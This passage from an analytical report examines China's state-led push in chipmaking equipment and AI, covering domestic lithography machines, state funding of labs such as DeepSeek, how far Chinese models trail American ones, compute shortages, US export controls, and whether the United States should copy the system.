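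China started producing its own immersion lithography machines in July 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna, is a little-known state-owned company founded in 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. It took in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei's suppliers. The plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers.

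ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines would be about 4% of that. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. If its shipments rise at the same rate, it will ship about 169, and China's 20 would be about 12% of that. If Aishengna meets its target, that would be quick growth from a very low base, but supplier delays have already limited output this year.

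The same article describes the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in June expected China to make immersion machines at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Production has started earlier than that forecast suggested, and the forecast now looks too slow. But it could still be right, because five machines that still need testing are not commercial-scale production.

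Reuters' source said the domestic machines remain far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a chip factory needs machines that line up successive layers accurately, work quickly and stay reliable over thousands of wafers. Chinese chipmakers also keep buying from ASML, which made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. They may be stocking up before export controls tighten, but they clearly don't think domestic machines can replace ASML's yet.

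Huawei is also funding lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, calls this project management. Lin argues that a prototype is of little use unless thousands of vendors and customers act together, and that someone has to organize them. Lu and He made a similar case for a powerful commission in the bomb programme, though here a company does the organizing.

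The flagship machine, which Yuliangsheng co-developed, reportedly uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came out of old ASML machines, China could build only as many copies as it can find lenses for. SMEE puts the domestic share of key components in its chipmaking systems at more than 90%, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but a machine could reach that share and still depend on a foreign lens.

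The DUV machines support Groenewegen-Lau's prediction, since ASML has dominated this proven technology for two decades and China is now producing a version of it. It is less clear how much credit the new whole-nation system deserves. Export controls gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to try domestic equipment they had long avoided, and Huawei needed new suppliers after the United States restricted its trade in 2019. These pressures might have produced some progress even without a Party commission. Lithography is also an unusually high priority, so success there would be weak evidence of how the system handles its many other priorities.

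### How long EUV might take

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came 18 years later, in 2019. China's target of three to five years from prototype to chips is much shorter, but the two periods are not directly comparable because they end at different points.

| | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Working prototype, 2001 | Commercial chips, 2019 | 18 years |
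| Shenzhen project | Prototype, early 2025 | Working chips on the prototype, 2028 or 2030 | 3 to 5 years |

A working chip shows that the machine can print a usable circuit, while commercial production requires printing millions of chips at an acceptable cost. ASML's closest equivalent to the Chinese target is probably a test chip that the American companies AMD and IBM announced in 2008, with one layer printed on an early ASML EUV machine. That was seven years after ASML's prototype. The Chinese target is faster, but by much less than when it is compared with the 18 years ASML took to reach commercial production.

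ASML then needed another 11 years to reach commercial chips. If China made its first working chips in 2028 or 2030, it would reach commercial chips around 2040 at ASML's pace, or in the mid-2030s if it took half as long. A faster pace is plausible because China is copying a finished design with the help of people who worked on the original. But ASML could buy from the best suppliers in the world, while the Shenzhen team has to replace them or find their products second-hand.

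In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a prototype EUV light source that it hopes to commercialize within three to five years. That target covers only the light source, which would still have to work with mirrors, wafer handling and many other parts of an EUV machine.

The prototype's output is 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production. Companies don't always measure power at the same point in the machine, but the gap is large. A dimmer light has to shine on each wafer for longer, so the factory makes fewer chips per hour.

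Specialists differ on how long this will take. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls that a Chinese DUV machine caused excitement a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production. He suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a good enough Chinese light source is certainly feasible and that only the timing is in doubt.

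## Evidence from AI companies, and the argument about competition with the United States

Chinese AI companies have come much closer to their foreign rivals than Chinese lithography has, and with less direction from the state. In early December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American model. The state supplies computing power, data and customers, but it did not spot most of the companies that now lead.

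### What the state supplies

The state helps AI developers mainly by organizing shared resources, above all computing power. According to the early 2024 MERICS report *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, the national planning agency launched a project in 2021 to link data centers across the country and process more data in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, runs a key part of the network with Huawei. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, expected computing to become like electricity, which people pay for without caring where it comes from.

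The network can combine different kinds of chips, which helps when the best ones are scarce. It is probably less useful for training the largest models, because that usually takes thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them.

Other help is more local, such as computing subsidies for small developers. Beijing's city government has opened some public data for training and expects the stronger firms in its partnership scheme to share their computing power. Procurement rules and cheap electricity also steer customers toward Chinese chips.

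Peng Cheng Laboratory is the clearest example of the new whole-nation system in AI, since it says on its website that it implements the system. It has trained its own language model, PengCheng Mind, and Huawei used the lab's computers in developing another family of models, PanGu. Other organizations developed the Chinese models that have drawn the most attention abroad.

The government also tried to pick leading companies. In July 2023 it chose Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to develop national standards for large language models. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, was on the list. Writing standards is different from building the best model, but the list gives some idea of which companies officials thought mattered.

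In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist on a national political advisory body, complained that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for Two Bombs, One Satellite. He was probably right about the waste, but if the state had followed his advice then, it would most likely have backed the best-known companies, which did not yet include DeepSeek.

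### Who paid for the leading models

Until June 2026, DeepSeek's only funder was the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to Sacra, a company-research firm. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, about 17 months before any state fund invested in it.

In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the Big Fund was leading DeepSeek's first outside funding round, but this turned out to be wrong. According to the South China Morning Post, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, nearly half the total. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists Tencent at 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL at 5 billion. A different state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, contributed 1 billion, or about 2% of the round.

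The state may have more influence than that share suggests. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* relays a report, which Reuters could not verify, that all investors except the state fund have no votes and must hold their stakes for five years.

In *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*, Johnson (2025) argues that the Party is drawing companies like DeepSeek into its plans. Under a 2025 policy, firms on major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools. Johnson expects them to share data and align their research with state priorities in return for capital and contracts. This forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek succeeded, and he gives no example of the company changing its research to suit the government. In December 2026 DeepSeek released software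 for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips. This fits Johnson's argument, but DeepSeek also had a commercial motive, because American chips are hard to get.

Other companies may have depended more on the state. Alibaba was one of the six firms chosen in 2023, and Fortune's article described the state's investment in DeepSeek as more than a one-off.

American developers accuse Chinese companies of making progress through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot denies this and credits the performance of its Kimi K3 model to original design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot released the better Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defenses. This is decent evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation, but it doesn't show how much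 distillation helped, since a company can design its own model and still train it on another model's answers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most independent estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, but they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, compares the two countries' models on an index that combines many tests. It also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

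Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at when a public American model first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity skills, where the leading open model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu.

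| Comparison | Measured by | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, by length of task | Mozilla | about 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and American models, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

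The answer also depends on the date. Raschka puts the gap at only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available to download. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 55 on a separate index in its profile, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. When the model launched in October, only one American model scored higher, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, the top closed models were 11 or 12 points ahead (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

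Public tests probably make Chinese models look slightly better than they are. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for. The gap can also be much larger for a particular skill. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a US and UK government evaluation of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. None of these comparisons include models that companies haven't released.

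### The shortage of compute

Limited computing power seems to be Chinese AI companies' biggest handicap. On 6 December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed mainly a lack of compute, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Yan might prefer to blame compute rather than his own team, but independent figures support his explanation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

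The shortage also forces companies to economize. Yan claimed that redesigning M4 had made it 55 times more efficient than two months earlier.

Much of China's hope for more compute rests on Huawei. The company aims to have its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original schedule, and to release upgrades annually through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in Global Times. Even if Huawei meets these targets, it still has to get enough chips made. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, names advanced manufacturing as a key area where China lags.

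Chinese companies are also trying to compensate for weaker chips by connecting thousands of them (Hsiao, 2026, *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite*). In October 2026 the computer maker Sugon showed the hardware of Sugon 8000, a cluster that can hold more than 100,000 domestic AI chips and connects to the national computing network. The cluster can train large models as well as run scientific calculations, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026).

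The claims about Sugon 8000 come from Sugon and state media. The number of chips is a poor measure of performance because each chip may be much slower than Nvidia's. The ten projects Sugon presented were in fields such as materials, weather and energy exploration, so they provide little evidence about the use of Sugon 8000 for leading language models.

Some companies do report training language models on Chinese chips. Chi and Xu describe a model that the state-owned China Telecom trained on 8,192 Ascend chips and another that the delivery company Meituan trained on 50,000 domestic chips. Zhipu's cluster of 100,000 domestic chips is better known, but according to Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, the company used it to run a model in a trial before release, which demands less of the connections between chips than training does.

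The new whole-nation system therefore seems to matter for AI mostly through chips and data centers. If Chinese companies eventually get enough domestic computing power, the state will deserve more credit for their later models than for the ones that made them famous.

### Do export controls slow China or spur it on?

Export controls seem to do both. The broad American controls of October 2022 can't have created the new whole-nation system, because the Party called for it in 2019. The national computing network also came before those controls, in 2021. But Washington had restricted Huawei's trade earlier in 2019, so American pressure may still have contributed.

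There is good evidence that the controls have slowed China. Reuters' sources on the EUV project said the controls had held back chipmaking, and Yan's complaint suggests the shortage affects models too. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast its next quarter's results without any data-center computing revenue from China. Chen's article in a state newspaper has a passage headed "Restrictions spur innovation", but it also quotes an analyst who says the controls have raised costs and uncertainty.

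The same analyst says the controls have encouraged Chinese companies to coordinate their investment. When the AI company SenseTime released a model in November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. This is expensive because each maker's chips need their own software adjustments, and developers would have less reason to help if they could rely on Nvidia. The German broadcaster DW also links the controls to Chinese companies' preference for open models built on "good enough" technology.

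The export controls hurt China sooner than they help it. Chinese developers lack compute now, while the extra demand for domestic chips may take years to result in good ones. The controls therefore make most sense if the next few years of AI development are decisive, and less if the competition lasts for decades.

The United States is still tightening its export controls. A rule issued on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for some transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing to companies based in China. Johnson had warned that controls would become harder to apply as the Party blurred the line between civilian and strategic users. The new rule partly avoids this problem because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters.

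### Adoption or AGI

In DigiChina's forum on the 2025 Politburo session, Kristy Loke argued that Beijing believes it can win the AI competition through adoption, without racing to AGI. As evidence, she said that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and access to compute and data instead of putting its key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions".

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society interpreted the session as a response to what Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat. He argued that they increasingly believed the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage. He concluded that Xi and the Politburo were now competing for "AI supremacy".

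Loke and Triolo disagree less than they seem to. Triolo doesn't claim that China is racing to AGI, and a government that feels threatened could still think adoption is the best response. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute suggested that Chinese officials tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. The newsletter ChinaTalk found the session ambiguous. Xi put no particular emphasis on AGI, but he called for national planning of compute, which one would also expect before a push for AGI.

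Evidence since then, including the Five-Year Plan's emphasis on adoption, mostly favors Loke. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that most Chinese labs publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors. This attracts users, their experience helps improve the models, and the better models attract more users. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

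Some companies are more ambitious. Liang has promised DeepSeek's investors that he will pursue AGI, and his managers have told them that research will come before short-term revenue, according to Fortune. The state fund still invested, so Beijing evidently doesn't object to the goal. But a government racing to AGI would probably have supplied more than 2% of DeepSeek's funding round. A secret state programme is possible, though it would have to compete with everyone else for scarce chips.

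### Should the United States copy the system?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style effort to reach AGI. One objection is that this would copy a Chinese programme that may not exist. Luong's paper for the same Commission describes a Chinese strategy of cheap, open models and widespread use, which bears little resemblance to the Manhattan Project.

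Even if the United States should want AGI first whatever China does, as the Commission's supporters could reply, that doesn't explain why the government should organize the work. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and private companies built them. Building AGI also lacks the single clear goal that Li and Yu saw in the Manhattan Project.

Cheung makes a more modest proposal, for an American science organization whose head has cabinet rank. His model is Vannevar Bush, who played a key role in American research during the Second World War. Cheung complains that competing departments share responsibility for science policy, and that the White House office nominally in charge is small and low-ranking. He doesn't think the United States needs anything as centralized as China's system.

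He also worries about money, because the government proposed cutting federal science funding by 22% for 2026. A cabinet secretary might resist such cuts, but could just as easily carry them out. Cheung's proposal is better suited to public research than to AI models, which companies pay for themselves.

Some Chinese scholars argue that the United States already has an "implicit national system" for AI. They have a point, because the US government funds university research, buys advanced technology for its armed forces and uses export controls against a foreign competitor. But by that standard many large countries have a national system, and the term no longer includes the central command with authority over every ministry that the Party considers special about its own.
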